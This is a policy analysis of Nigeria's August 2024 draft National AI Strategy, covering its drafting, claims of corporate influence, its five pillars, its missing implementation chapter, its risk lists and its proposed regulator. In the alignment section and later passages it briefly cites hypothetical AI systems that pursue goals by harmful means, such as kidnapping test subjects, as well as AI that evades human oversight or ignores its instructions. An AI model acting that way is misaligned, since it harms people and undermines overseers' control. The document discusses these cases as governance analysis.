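# Nigeria's draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of August 2024 and its treatment of AI risk

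## How the draft was written and what it proposes

In August 2024, Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, then led by Bosun Tijani, published a draft plan for how the country would develop, use and govern artificial intelligence, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, and asked for public comment. The draft covers 2024 to 2028 and runs to just over 70 pages. Most of it discusses what Nigeria could gain from AI and how to achieve those gains, and a smaller part deals with risk, ethics and regulation. The ministry published a revised version in September 2025.

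The ministry makes technology policy, and the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) carries it out. NITDA's legal remit ranges from planning and research to the regulation of information technology, according to IAPP's *Nigeria's seeks public input for national AI policy*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals. The ministry asked the public to send comments on the draft to the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research centre within NITDA that dates from 2020. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, which limits what organisations may do with personal data, is the existing Nigerian law that bears most directly on AI. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission enforces it.

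### From white paper to workshop

NITDA had begun work on a strategy before Tijani's ministry took it up, and the privacy lawyer Olumide Babalola recalls an attempt in 2021. In a white paper of 28 August 2023, also titled *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), the ministry announced that it would bring in leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world. To find them, staff used Lens, a database of scholarly literature, from which they took 1,349 AI publications by authors at Nigerian institutions and the top 50,000 AI journal articles worldwide for each year from 2018 to 2023. Listing each article once for each of its authors gave about 1.2 million records. The white paper's case for having a strategy took up a few paragraphs and rested mainly on economic forecasts, with a passage on bias, transparency, privacy and the automation of jobs.

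Drafting began at a workshop in Abuja from 15 to 18 April 2024, with over 120 participants from universities, companies, government and civil society. According to the draft's appendix, they formed eight working groups: talent, research, sector adoption, policy and governance, infrastructure, international collaboration, ethics and social impact, and safety and regulation. Each group set goals, chose initiatives and drew up a roadmap with timelines and indicators.

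The drafters credit the safety and regulation group with defining ways to reduce risk. But where they match the groups' goals to the finished strategy, they write a paragraph on each of the other seven groups and include the safety group only in the diagram that follows.

According to Babalola, Tijani released the draft on 3 August 2024. The OECD, which keeps a database of national AI policies, says that public feedback, expert review and online meetings then ran until January 2025.

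### Who took part, and the charge of corporate influence

The draft thanks organisations, including Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria, but does not list the people who contributed. The 2025 strategy, published in full as NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with such a list. It has 151 entries, one of them a repeat. University staff account for about a third. Huawei has seven entries, Meta five, Microsoft five, Amazon three and Google two, together 22 entries, or about one in seven. Nigeria's data protection regulator has one, under its former name. Local firms with a stake in the outcome also took part, including Awarri, a start-up with four entries that is building a Nigerian multilingual language model with NITDA. The list covers the whole consultation and does not show who attended the workshop, who reviewed the draft later or who wrote what.

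Some of the same companies helped pay for the workshop. In the ministry's report of the opening, *Dr. Tijani Declares Artificial Intelligence Workshop Open* (2024), the minister thanks Google, Meta and Microsoft as co-sponsors, along with the foundation Luminate and the United Nations bodies UNESCO and UNDP.

*Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, an April 2026 article in the online law journal Just Security, treats Nigeria as perhaps the most instructive case on the continent. It argues that companies that should be regulated are helping to write the rules, and that the word "development" hides this conflict of interest by making a company that funds a strategy look like a donor. Samuel Ugwumba (2026) makes the same case in much the same words on the Oxford law faculty's blog, and calls the result regulatory capture.

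The Just Security article concerns the 2025 strategy, but its main textual evidence is already in the draft. On page 10 the drafters summarise *AI Sprinters*, a Google report for developing countries, and write that its four recommendations will guide Nigeria's strategy. One is a "cloud-first" policy for all infrastructure, which means renting computing power from providers such as Google before building one's own. The draft's measures include obvious counterparts to the other three, which are national skills programmes, modern data systems and regulation that makes AI easier to adopt, but not to cloud-first, the recommendation from which Google stands to earn most directly. The infrastructure measures call for national computing centres and list less dependence on "virtual AI environments" as an intended outcome. The passage on page 10 shows that Google's thinking reached the drafters, but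 it is weak evidence that Google got the policy it wanted.

The article also cites a $2.1 million Google fund in support of the strategy. In *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Olumide Balogun, who directs Google's business in West Africa, says the money goes to several non-profit organisations that will teach advanced AI at universities, run a contest for developers, and train young people and public institutions in online safety. None of the money pays for drafting, but it gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with Google.

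Chinasa T. Okolo, a researcher on AI governance in Africa, is listed as a contributor to the strategy, which makes her criticism harder to dismiss as an outsider's. In *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, published in Pan African Review, she writes that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's strategy. She also worries about the influence of foundations and aid agencies that pay for AI policy work. She told the AI Now Institute, a US research group, that Meta had taken part in drafting. Her proposals include giving regulators their own public funding and requiring companies to disclose their lobbying and the terms of their partnerships with governments.

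Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have answered these critics directly. The closest thing to a reply predates the criticism and comes from an October 2024 interview, geopolitique.eu's *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024). When the interviewer asked how Nigeria would keep partnerships with Microsoft, Google and the Gates Foundation from simply importing foreign solutions, Tijani replied that the partners fund local start-ups and research, and train officials, and that governments cannot do these things alone. This is a fair answer about who benefits from the money, but it doesn't address who should write the rules.

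Official language has since shifted. NITDA's director general warns that relying on foreign AI systems could undermine Nigeria's sovereignty (The Guardian Nigeria, *NITDA cautions Nigeria against relying on foreign AI systems*, 2026). iAfrica, summarizing a report by the news site Rest of World, lists Nigeria among the countries whose later draft AI policies treat dependence on US technology firms as a threat.

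### Vision, objectives and pillars

The vision in the draft is for Nigeria to become a "global leader" in putting AI to use, with innovation that is ethical and leaves nobody out, and with sustainable development as the result. Under it stand three broad objectives:

- economic growth and competitiveness, which includes higher productivity, new industries and foreign investment;
- social development and inclusion, which includes better access to health care, education and financial services;
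- technological advancement and leadership, which includes Nigerian research expertise.

Ethical and regulatory frameworks appear here too, as one item under technological leadership.

The draft's measures fall under five pillars. Each pillar has objectives, expected outcomes and "strategies", meaning the actions the government would take.

| Pillar | Objectives | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building foundational AI infrastructure | 1 | 4 |
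| 2. Building and sustaining a world-class AI ecosystem | 3 | 7 |
| 3. Accelerating AI adoption and sector transformation | 5 | 12 |
| 4. Ensuring responsible and ethical AI development | 2 | 5 |
| 5. Developing a robust AI governance framework | 1 | 4 |

Pillars 1 to 3 contain 23 of the 32 measures and aim to bring more AI into the country. Pillars 4 and 5 would create ethical principles, an expert group and a regulator.

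Talent has no pillar of its own, which is odd because it had its own working group and, as TechCabal's *Nigeria's tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria* reports, comes first in the ministry's general strategic plan. The drafters put the recruitment of experts from abroad in pillar 2 and the training of Nigerians in pillar 3.

### Pillar 1: computing power and electricity

The draft counts six data centres in Nigeria. The government would add national high-performance computing centres, with clusters of processors powerful enough for AI research, and open them to researchers, start-ups and other businesses. It would also support the development of AI chips and software, favouring Nigerian products. It would grant AI "pioneer status", meaning tax breaks and other incentives, to attract private investment in data centres and in edge computing stations, which process data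 close to where people use it. The drafters expect private investment to rise within three years.

The draft's most specific measure would require each AI cluster to take less than half of its power from the national grid, so that households keep their supply, and the rest from clean sources. This is one of the few limits in the draft that an inspector could check with a meter. It also reflects the poor state of the grid. The appendix describes frequent outages that interrupt model training, and energy prices high enough to put companies off AI. The draft doesn't estimate what it would cost to generate the rest of the power.

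A small pilot of the computing plan was already under way. The ministry announced in *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) that a private company, 21st Century Technologies, would invest over $2 million in graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on. Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned company, would house them in its data centre, and researchers, start-ups and government bodies would use them through NCAIR.

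### Pillar 2: partners and talent from abroad

Pillar 2 of the draft mainly proposes new organisations. A partnership platform would bring together universities, companies, government and civil society to build marketable AI products. A National AI Collaboration Office would form an alliance with leading research institutions and companies abroad. The Nigerian AI Partnership for Commercialisation Excellence would help researchers find entrepreneurs and investors. The planned alliance with foreign companies is relevant to the later complaints about corporate influence.

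The Nigerian AI Talent Transfer Program would offer foreign experts incentives to work in Nigeria. The draft does not specify the incentives or explain why they would keep these experts in the country when Nigeria is losing its own specialists.

The remaining measures are for start-ups and applied research. Accelerators would give promising AI companies concentrated support. Centres of excellence would each develop AI for a particular sector, train people and provide computing resources, in rural areas as well as cities. An annual national conference would bring researchers and industry together. The draft leaves open how the centres of excellence, the computing centres of pillar 1 and the existing NCAIR would divide their work, and some of their services would overlap.

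### Pillar 3: use across the economy

The government would begin with "lighthouse projects", which would showcase AI in fields such as farming, health care and finance. Sector roadmaps would then guide each industry in adopting it. The government would also encourage adoption through investment incentives, a programme to move technology from research institutions to businesses, and yearly summits and hackathons. It would hold a grant competition for AI projects on problems such as climate change and waste, and separately support the adoption of these projects.

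The draft proposes common quality standards for the data that AI systems use, and an Open Data Initiative through which public bodies and companies would share their data. It describes Nigerian datasets as often inaccurate or incomplete, in formats that differ between organisations. Standards would help with the formats but would do less about the shortage of data, which the draft also reports.

The government would reform curricula, train teachers and retrain workers. It would also create a National AI Research and Development Fund and build a fast network to link universities and research institutes. The draft doesn't specify the fund's size or source of money.

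### The 70% target

The draft's boldest numerical target, in a text box under pillar 2, is to equip at least 70% of Nigeria's young workforce, aged 16 to 35, with AI-related skills and knowledge, and thereby cut unemployment by five percentage points. The drafters ask that women make up 50% of this group and that disabled people be well represented. They set no separate deadline for this target and do not define an AI-related skill, so it is unclear whether knowing how to put a question to a chatbot would be enough or whether a course in machine learning would be needed.

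The draft's own figures make the target look remote:

- Broadband: the average download speed is about 35 megabits per second, against a world average of 93. Nigeria ranks 111th in the world for mobile connections and 140th for fixed ones.
- Research: Nigeria spends about 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, against a world average of 2.2%.
- Teaching: only a fraction of universities offer AI courses, and many of those lack the equipment.
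- Emigration: 474 Nigerian technology workers moved to the UK on its technology talent visa between 2014 and 2021, and in 2021 Nigerians made up 11.3% of applicants worldwide.

The emigration figure is the weakest of these pieces of evidence. A few hundred people over seven years is a tiny number in a country of over 200 million, though the people who get this kind of visa are the sort of specialists who could teach others.

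The target's scale is a bigger problem. By the draft's figures, about 28% of Nigerians, some 56 million people, are between 15 and 29 years old. Even if only half of them are in the workforce, 70% of that group is nearly 20 million people. The ministry's existing training scheme, 3 Million Technical Talent, aims to train three million people in all kinds of technical skills over four years. The drafters also put youth literacy at 75%, so meeting the target would require nearly every young worker who can read to have AI skills.

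The draft sets a 70% target for AI skills, the same percentage as the ministry's separate goal for digital literacy by 2027. In the interview with geopolitique.eu, Tijani called digital skills a "completely different ballgame" from basic digital literacy. He expected poor connectivity to make even the literacy goal hard to reach, and thought the larger fibre-optic network would take three to five years to build.

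Critics told the minister at the time that Nigeria's AI plans were premature while electricity and education were so poor. TechCabal reported from a conference in Lagos that Tijani disagreed, saying that a government with vision cannot confine itself to those problems and that digitising African data for language models is a business opportunity for Nigerians. This is a reason to start on AI early, but it doesn't show that 70% is the right number.

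### The empty chapter

Page 44 of the draft, titled "Implementation Plan", has four headings with no text under them: governance structure and coordination, key milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and resource allocation and funding. The draft does not specify which agency would build the computing centres, in what order the 32 measures would come, how the government would measure progress, or what any of it would cost. Its introduction, however, calls for "accountable indicators, measurable objectives, and investment targets". A later table lists a funding shortfall as a risk to the strategy, and its recommendations include securing more funding.

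The blank page is more puzzling because the groundwork seems to have existed. The working groups drew up roadmaps in April, and the ministry's closing statement, *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop*, said the workshop's draft included an implementation roadmap and governance structures. Around the time of the workshop, Inside Business' *Nigeria's AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding* reported that some money had arrived too, but the August draft does not mention it. The sum is modest beside the $2 billion that Tijani cited for the fibre-optic network.

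Babalola raised the gap at the start of his public comment, which is mostly about privacy and data protection. He wrote that he had struggled to find the document's purpose, and that a national strategy should communicate how the government will allocate resources to reach its goals. He wrote that this allocation was "either omitted or hidden" in the draft, though he said he stood to be corrected. The law firm Olaniwun Ajayi, in its *Overview of Nigeria's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), read the draft more favourably, as a blueprint for establishing a framework for responsible use of AI, though such a blueprint is still some way from a plan.

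Babalola is only half right about the draft's purpose. The vision is in the executive summary and the objectives are on page 26, but a reader has to get through a long introduction to reach them, and "global leader" is more an aspiration than a purpose. He is right about resources, as the blank page 44 shows.

The ministry released the strategy as a consultation draft, and it was visibly unfinished. The foreword and the call to action are also blank, one diagram still uses an older set of pillar names, and the introduction to pillar 4 calls it pillar 3. It would therefore be unfair to read the empty chapter as a decision to do without a budget or a timetable. But consultation is when outsiders can tell a government that its plan costs too much or gives a job to the wrong agency, and the ministry left out the chapter they needed to do so.

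## What the draft counts as an AI risk

The draft discusses risk on pages 22 and 23 and in eight finished pages after the blank implementation chapter. It uses "risk" to mean a fault in an AI system, such as a hiring program that marks down women; a harm to society, such as mass unemployment; or an event that could make the strategy itself fail, such as a shortage of money. The third kind is the only one for which the draft gives a remedy for every risk.

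### Faults in AI systems

The draft strategy lists four things to check in an AI system: accuracy, bias, transparency and governance. It says inaccurate systems can harm individuals or "humanity at large". Bias can come from the training data or the algorithm, and removing a sensitive trait such as ethnicity from the data reduces accuracy somewhat. Most AI systems cannot explain their outputs, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a harmful decision. Under governance, the draft mainly recommends remedies: testing, monitoring, audits, human oversight, and keeping old copies of datasets so that developers can rebuild earlier versions of a program.

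Deleting a trait from the data may not remove the bias either. *Responsible AI and the challenge of AI risk* (2023), a survey report by the accounting firm KPMG, gives the example of a model that has no data on gender but can still guess it from first names. The drafters make the same point on page 37, where they worry that AI could entrench existing inequalities in a country as diverse as Nigeria. Their most specific example for Nigeria is in the appendix, where they warn that insecurity could make AI for security work more biased.

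They also describe three trade-offs for governments and attribute them to "domain theories and practice across nations". In fact all three appear in a paper from one consultancy, PwC's *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which uses survey data from 2019:

- Innovation and regulation: strict rules on data can leave developers unable to train their systems properly.
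- The individual and the state: governments want data to prevent harm, and citizens want privacy.
- Transparency and vulnerability: the easier a system is to understand, the easier it may be to attack.

In drawing on PwC, the drafters leave out its point that regulation can also speed up innovation, for instance by settling who is liable for a self-driving car. PwC also reports that chief executives in Germany, the US and the UK were open to regulating how the government collects and uses citizens' data. The drafters write that these executives were open to "government regulations on data collection", which describes rules made by the government rather than limits on it. They sensibly add that Nigeria should survey its citizens before it makes privacy policy, but none of the 32 measures provides for a survey.

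### The NIST framework and its missing trait

For a way to manage risk, the drafters turn to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance with four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who answers for AI risk.
- Map: work out where the organisation uses AI, for what purpose and whom it could affect.
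- Measure: test for the risks and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act.

For instance, a hospital with an AI system that reads X-rays would put someone in charge of the system, work out which patients it could harm, test how often it misses a disease, and then fix, restrict or drop it.

The draft's discussion under the heading "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria" mentions no Nigerian agency, sector or example. It also wrongly states that NIST gives a trustworthy AI system six characteristics. The relevant chapter of the framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven.

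| NIST's text | The draft's version |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Validity and dependability |
| Safe | (missing) |
| Secure and resilient | Security and resiliency |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency and accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability and explicability |
| Privacy-enhanced | Improved privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness, with zero negative biases |

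NIST uses a definition of safety in which a system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It calls for the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death. It suggests precautions including simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down or let a person step in.

The omission of safety looks accidental. The synonyms suggest a paraphrase, perhaps second-hand, that dropped one item. On page 23 the draft repeats, almost word for word, a line from NIST's passage on safety about learning from transport and health care, and its proposed risk management framework would cover safety. But the draft never mentions the ability to shut a system down, which NIST discusses under safety.

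"Zero negative biases" is also a standard no developer could meet. NIST asks only that organisations manage harmful bias, and warns that a system can still be unfair after they do, for example because disabled people cannot use it.

The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, written with the group AI Safety Nigeria, that the 2025 strategy still refers to the framework. The draft lists misinformation as a risk, so Nigeria would do well to write its own guidance on it rather than rely on a US document that may soon drop the subject.

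### Twenty-five risk factors

On pages 47 to 50, the drafters sort 25 "risk factors" into four categories: economic, ethical, societal and AI model. In the text before the list they discuss PwC, KPMG and McKinsey. They do not cite the likeliest source for nearly half of it, Marr (2023), in *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence*, a web article by a business author. Twelve of Marr's 15 headings are in the draft word for word, and a thirteenth, on security, is there in other words. The drafters may have found the headings on another page, but the match is too close for chance. The closest source for each factor is as follows:

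- PwC: job displacement, inability to quantify the return on investment, loss of institutional knowledge, "lack of value", value alignment, goal alignment, reputational risk, and an "intelligent divide".
- KPMG: data integrity, statistical validity, model accuracy, and resiliency and reliability.
- Marr: lack of transparency, privacy, cybersecurity, concentration of power, dependence on AI, economic inequality, legal and regulatory challenges, an AI arms race, loss of human connection, misinformation and manipulation, unintended consequences, and existential risks.
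- No close match: skill shortage.

The draft strategy credits McKinsey with a list of unintended consequences, which it describes as "both maliciously intended and unintentional", but McKinsey's contribution is hard to find.

KPMG's four factors come from its September 2022 survey of 140 executives at US companies with revenue above $1 billion. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the executives ranked the risks by how badly each could hurt their own business. The survey is a reasonable source for what can go wrong inside a model, but weak evidence about harm to Nigerian society.

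The draft uses risk labels from KPMG and PwC without defining them. KPMG explains each of its risks with a question. For statistical validity, for example, it asks whether a model measures what its designers built it to measure. PwC's "lack of values", an ethical risk, appears in the draft's figures as "lack of value", which a reader could easily take for a poor return on investment.

Bias is missing from the 25 risks, although the drafters discuss it at length elsewhere. Marr lists bias and discrimination, KPMG lists fairness, and PwC lists a risk of bias among its business-level risks, so the drafters passed over it in all three. The omission is probably another oversight, but it means the drafters never scored one of their main concerns.

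The drafters present their scoring in three figures. One charts each factor's impact, another charts its probability, and the third is a matrix that plots the factors on axes from 0 to 5. Such a matrix is meant to identify the risks that are both likely and serious, but nobody outside the drafting team can check the result because the drafters do not explain who gave the scores, what evidence they used or what a score of 3 means. They also do not give a mitigation for each factor, despite the chapter's title, "Risks and Mitigation Strategies". Other parts of the draft do address some of the factors, for example through retraining for workers who lose their jobs.

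### Alignment and existential risk

The draft names goal alignment, value alignment and existential risks in its figures but does not explain them. PwC, the source of the two alignment labels, does not define them either. Marr does briefly explain existential risk, saying that an AI that surpasses human intelligence might not share human values or priorities, and that the consequences could be catastrophic.

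*A Race to Extinction*, a Harvard International Review article that the draft cites, gives a fuller account. In one of its examples, an AI trained to pick strawberries may have learned to pick the nearest red object instead, in which case it will also pick red peppers in a new place. This is a failure of goal alignment, on the most natural reading of the term. In another example, an AI pursues the goal its makers asked for, a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but violates their values by kidnapping people as test subjects.

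The drafters cite this article on page 10, where they write that AI is becoming the basis for national competitiveness and that nations with better strategies "will leverage it to win". The article does say that leadership in AI brings economic and military advantages, but it argues that racing for them is an existential danger because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety, and it quotes a warning that the winner is at risk too. The neighbouring references fit their sentences, so this is unlikely to be a numbering error. In the drafters' defence, the article is about the United States and China racing to build AI as capable as a human, while they mainly mean competition to use AI well. It is still an odd source for a call to win, particularly since the draft strategy lists an AI arms race among its risks.

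The drafters also left out a risk that appears in PwC's paper, the inability to detect or control "rogue AI". PwC classes it as a business risk and considers business risks less important than national ones, which may be why a national strategy omits it. With this risk and NIST's "safe" both left out, the draft addresses human control of AI only in a passing mention of oversight on page 23 and a general principle about human agency.

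### Risks to the strategy

The last part of the chapter covers what could make the strategy fail. It follows a conventional process of identifying the risks, assessing them, planning mitigations, then monitoring and reviewing.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Planned mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shortfall | Medium | High | High | Raise public and private money; put cost-effective initiatives first; try public-private partnerships |
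| Lack of skilled workforce | Medium | High | High | Recruit from abroad and expand training; offer AI degrees; share knowledge internationally |
| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme | Adopt ethics principles; set clear rules; run public awareness campaigns |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High | Encrypt data and control access; promote good privacy practice; invest in cybersecurity |
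| Slow adoption by private sector | Medium | Medium | Medium | Offer tax incentives; showcase successes; work with industry associations |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High | Monitor AI trends; encourage adaptation; fund research |

These ratings are easier to follow than the scores for the 25 factors. Two highs make a risk extreme, a high and a medium make it high, and two mediums make it medium. The matrix after the table is less clear because its axes have percent signs but run from 0 to 6.

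Some of the likelihood ratings are hard to believe. The draft rates a shortage of skilled workers as only moderately likely, yet describes it on page 32 as an existing hurdle. It gives a funding shortfall the same rating, despite describing lack of money on page 37 as a "critical weakness" of AI in Nigeria.

The drafters rate only "ethical concerns" as an extreme risk, and they define it as "public distrust in AI" that results from problems such as bias and privacy violations. By this definition, a biased system poses no risk to the strategy if nobody notices the bias. In a text box on ethics, the drafters similarly warn that biased AI could reduce adoption, and in the appendix they list resistance to AI, out of fear of job losses and bias, as a threat. Two of the three mitigations, ethics principles and clear rules, could improve AI systems, but the third, an awareness campaign, could raise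 trust in systems that don't deserve it.

None of the table's 18 mitigations deals with alignment or existential risk. The closest is the plan to monitor AI trends, which might alert officials to a dangerous new capability but would not prepare them to respond. The 32 measures under the pillars mention neither subject, and the foresight study in pillar 4 is mostly about jobs and inequality.

### What Nigeria signed at Bletchley

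Nigeria had already agreed to stronger language when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The drafters mention this on page 12, far from the chapter on risk, and describe Nigeria as "committing to AI development that mitigates risk". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration at a summit in England, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

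The signatories were most concerned about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. They saw substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and wrote that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They resolved to identify shared risks, support international safety research, and develop national policies according to the level of risk, including tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector.

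The declaration is a political statement with no penalties, and it lets countries' approaches differ according to their circumstances, so Nigeria did not break it by publishing a strategy with little on frontier AI. But a signatory might be expected to plan for some ability to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, or at least to understand other countries' tests. None of the draft's measures specifically provides for this.

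In May 2024 Nigeria went further at a second summit, in Seoul. Buza and Taha report that it joined 27 other jurisdictions in committing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps make biological or chemical weapons and AI that evades human oversight. The draft does not mention Seoul, although the drafters were still looking up sources in mid-June, judging by the dates in their reference list.

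### Which risks should come first

The draft does not argue for an order of priority among AI risks, but the space it gives them implies one. Jobs, bias and poor data get several paragraphs in text boxes, while existential risk is only named.

There is a good case for that order. Nigeria builds no frontier models and has little influence over the companies that do. The Bletchley signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers. Nigeria can do little to bring about slower development or cooperation between the United States and China, the remedies in the Harvard International Review article. Job losses are a more immediate worry. The drafters cite a World Economic Forum forecast that 83 million jobs will disappear worldwide over five years and 69 million will be created, and they fear that Nigeria's labour market will adapt too slowly. Other governments in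 the region have similar priorities. In January 2026, according to Buza and Taha, the West African bloc ECOWAS resolved to write a regional framework on algorithmic bias, labour displacement and "information disorder".

However, a country can face the risks of frontier models without building any. Nigerians use imported AI, and a cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach them from anywhere. Buyers may also know less about a model's faults than its developers do. KPMG warns about "black box" models that companies get from others, sometimes hidden inside ordinary business software. Only 19% of the executives in its survey said they had the expertise to audit AI models themselves. Most Nigerian hospitals and ministries will probably find this harder than large US companies do.

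The case for putting jobs, bias and data first is persuasive, but it does not justify having no plan for severe risks. Some precautions help with both these priorities and severe risks. A Nigerian data protection directive that took effect in September 2025, which Buza and Taha describe, requires organisations to test AI tools in low-risk settings before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. A bank could apply these rules to a biased credit model or to an AI agent that ignores its instructions. But the directive covers only organisations that handle personal data, and it offers little protection against someone abroad who uses AI to attack Nigeria.

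## The draft's ethical principles, expert group and regulator

The draft's plans for controlling AI are in pillars 4 and 5, which contain nine of its 32 measures and take up about four pages. Under pillar 4, the government would appoint an ethics group, write ethical principles, assess AI projects, study the effects on jobs and reform the law. Under pillar 5, it would write national principles, a policy framework and a risk management framework, and create a regulator. Most of the measures are two or three sentences long.

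### The expert group and its principles

The AI Ethics Expert Group would have members from universities, industry, government and civil society, and would guide the writing and use of ethical principles. The draft also calls it the National AI Ethics Commission, which sounds like a more powerful body. It would both give "independent and objective advice" and oversee the ethical development and deployment of AI. To oversee companies, it would need at least a right to information from them, which the draft doesn't provide. The draft also doesn't specify who would appoint the members, or how a group with seats for industry and government would stay independent of both.

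The draft strategy suggests ten principles as a starting point: transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, diversity, inclusion, solidarity, humanity, decoloniality, responsible data governance, and technical robustness and safety. The list does not define them. Technical robustness and safety presumably means that a system works reliably, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and does not injure people. This principle includes safety, which the draft's summary of the NIST framework leaves out.

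Decoloniality is the most distinctive principle. Scholars use the word for efforts to undo the lasting effects of colonial rule on who holds power and whose knowledge counts. The draft comes closest to explaining it on page 11, where it says that locally developed AI suits African problems better than models from elsewhere, and that a homegrown strategy can help rebalance power. If applied as a rule, decoloniality could require a hospital to choose a diagnostic system tested on Nigerian patients, or a ministry to refuse a contract that gives a foreign company free use of citizens' records. It could also mean only a preference for local suppliers. Solidarity is even vaguer, though it might mean that people who gain from AI should help those who lose their jobs to it.

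To put the principles into practice, the government would develop a standard way to assess the ethics of an AI project before deployment and throughout its life. Assessing projects before deployment is sensible, because a harmful system is easier to stop before people depend on it. But the draft leaves open whether the developer, the expert group or the regulator would carry out the assessment, and whether a project that did badly could be blocked. Without a power to block projects, the assessment would have little effect.

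### Jobs, inequality and new laws

The other half of pillar 4 is about disruption to society. A foresight study would identify the industries and jobs most exposed to automation, estimate how many jobs could be lost, and examine how AI might widen gaps in skills and education. It would also look at communities with little access to technology.

The draft strategy's examples of legislative reform include retraining programmes, special unemployment benefits, and policies that encourage job sharing and shorter working hours. It also proposes laws to promote digital literacy, affordable internet access and community technology hubs. These reforms are expected to produce a broader legal framework that protects human rights and privacy, but none of the examples covers who pays when an AI system causes harm, what companies must disclose, or what powers a regulator would have over them.

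### Who would hold which power

The AI Governance Regulatory Body proposed in pillar 5 would be independent. It would oversee the use of the National AI Principles, ensure that organisations meet ethical standards, mediate disputes, and "adjudicate, review, and evaluate" uses of AI.

These are very different powers. An adviser can tell a bank that its credit model looks unfair. A body that sets standards can write the rule on what counts as unfair, and an adjudicator can decide that the bank broke it. It takes an enforcer to fine the bank or make it switch the model off. The draft divides these powers as follows:

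| Power | AI Ethics Expert Group | AI Governance Regulatory Body |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Yes, on AI ethics | Yes, through "clear guidance" |
| Set standards | Guides the writing of the ethical principles | Unclear |
| Oversee | Yes, ethical development and deployment | Yes, use of the National AI Principles |
| Adjudicate | No | Yes, and mediates disputes |
| Enforce | No | Yes, with no stated penalties |

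Responsibility for setting standards is the least clear, because the draft doesn't assign anyone to write the National AI Principles, the policy framework or the risk management framework. The risk framework is the obvious place for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the draft has only one sentence on it, about protocols for safety and security risks.

The relationship between the two sets of principles is just as unclear. Both the ethical principles of pillar 4 and the National AI Principles of pillar 5 would express Nigeria's core values and guide how people design, deploy and use AI. The draft doesn't explain why Nigeria needs both or which would prevail in a conflict. The regulator would enforce "ethical standards", which may or may not be the principles that the expert group helped to write. A company might not know which document it had to follow, a problem that a single list would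 have avoided.

The proposals also have no legal basis. A strategy is not binding, so a regulator would need an act of the National Assembly before it could demand records, suspend a system or impose a fine. The draft does not specifically propose such an act. It sets no penalties or route of appeal, and it has no budget because the implementation chapter is empty. The drafters may not have decided to create a regulator, since the conclusion describes the policy and governance group's goals under pillar 5 as "potential future considerations".

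### A Nigerian lender's credit scores

Under section 37 of the Data Protection Act, people already have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects (Glory Chidera Madueke, *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy*, allAfrica, 2026). This applies, for example, when a lender's software rejects a market trader's loan application and no employee looks at the case. The Act allows exceptions, but even then the trader can ask for a person to intervene, and she can give her side of the case and contest the decision.

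Lenders seem to neglect human review often. Madueke quotes the Data Protection Commission's annual report for 2024, which calls this neglect "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission also strongly suspected that organisations had refused many people benefits without giving the real reason. These are impressions rather than counts of cases, but they come from the body that enforces the Act.

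The draft's scheme could help the trader in two ways. An ethics assessment might catch a biased scoring model before it led a lender to refuse anyone a loan. The regulator could also take up cases that fall outside section 37, which covers only "solely" automated decisions. If an employee clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends, the lender can argue that a human made the decision. Madueke asks what would count as meaningful human review, and the draft would have been a good place to propose an answer.

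But the lender already has several regulators. Besides the Data Protection Commission, Nigeria has a competition and consumer protection commission, and the Central Bank of Nigeria supervises banks. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let the Central Bank supervise major financial technology companies more closely, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Senate Passes Bill to Place Major Fintechs Under CBN Regulation* (2026). The Central Bank also has some experience with AI models. Its June 2025 standards for software that detects money laundering and fraud require independent yearly checks of AI models for accuracy, fairness and bias, according to Buza and Taha. These standards don't cover loan decisions, but similar checks would suit credit models well.

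The draft strategy does not specify when the AI regulator would act and when it would leave a case to one of these bodies. A Data Protection Commission with the staff to enforce section 37 would probably help the trader more than a new body to complain to.

### A general-purpose model from abroad

A general-purpose model that a foreign company trains, and that Nigerians use for everything from homework to medical questions, would be harder to regulate. The draft's regulator would review "use cases and deployment of AI across entities", which would cover a Nigerian clinic that builds a chatbot on the model. This might cover the model's developer too, but the draft doesn't mention companies abroad, and a Nigerian regulator would have trouble making one hand over its test results.

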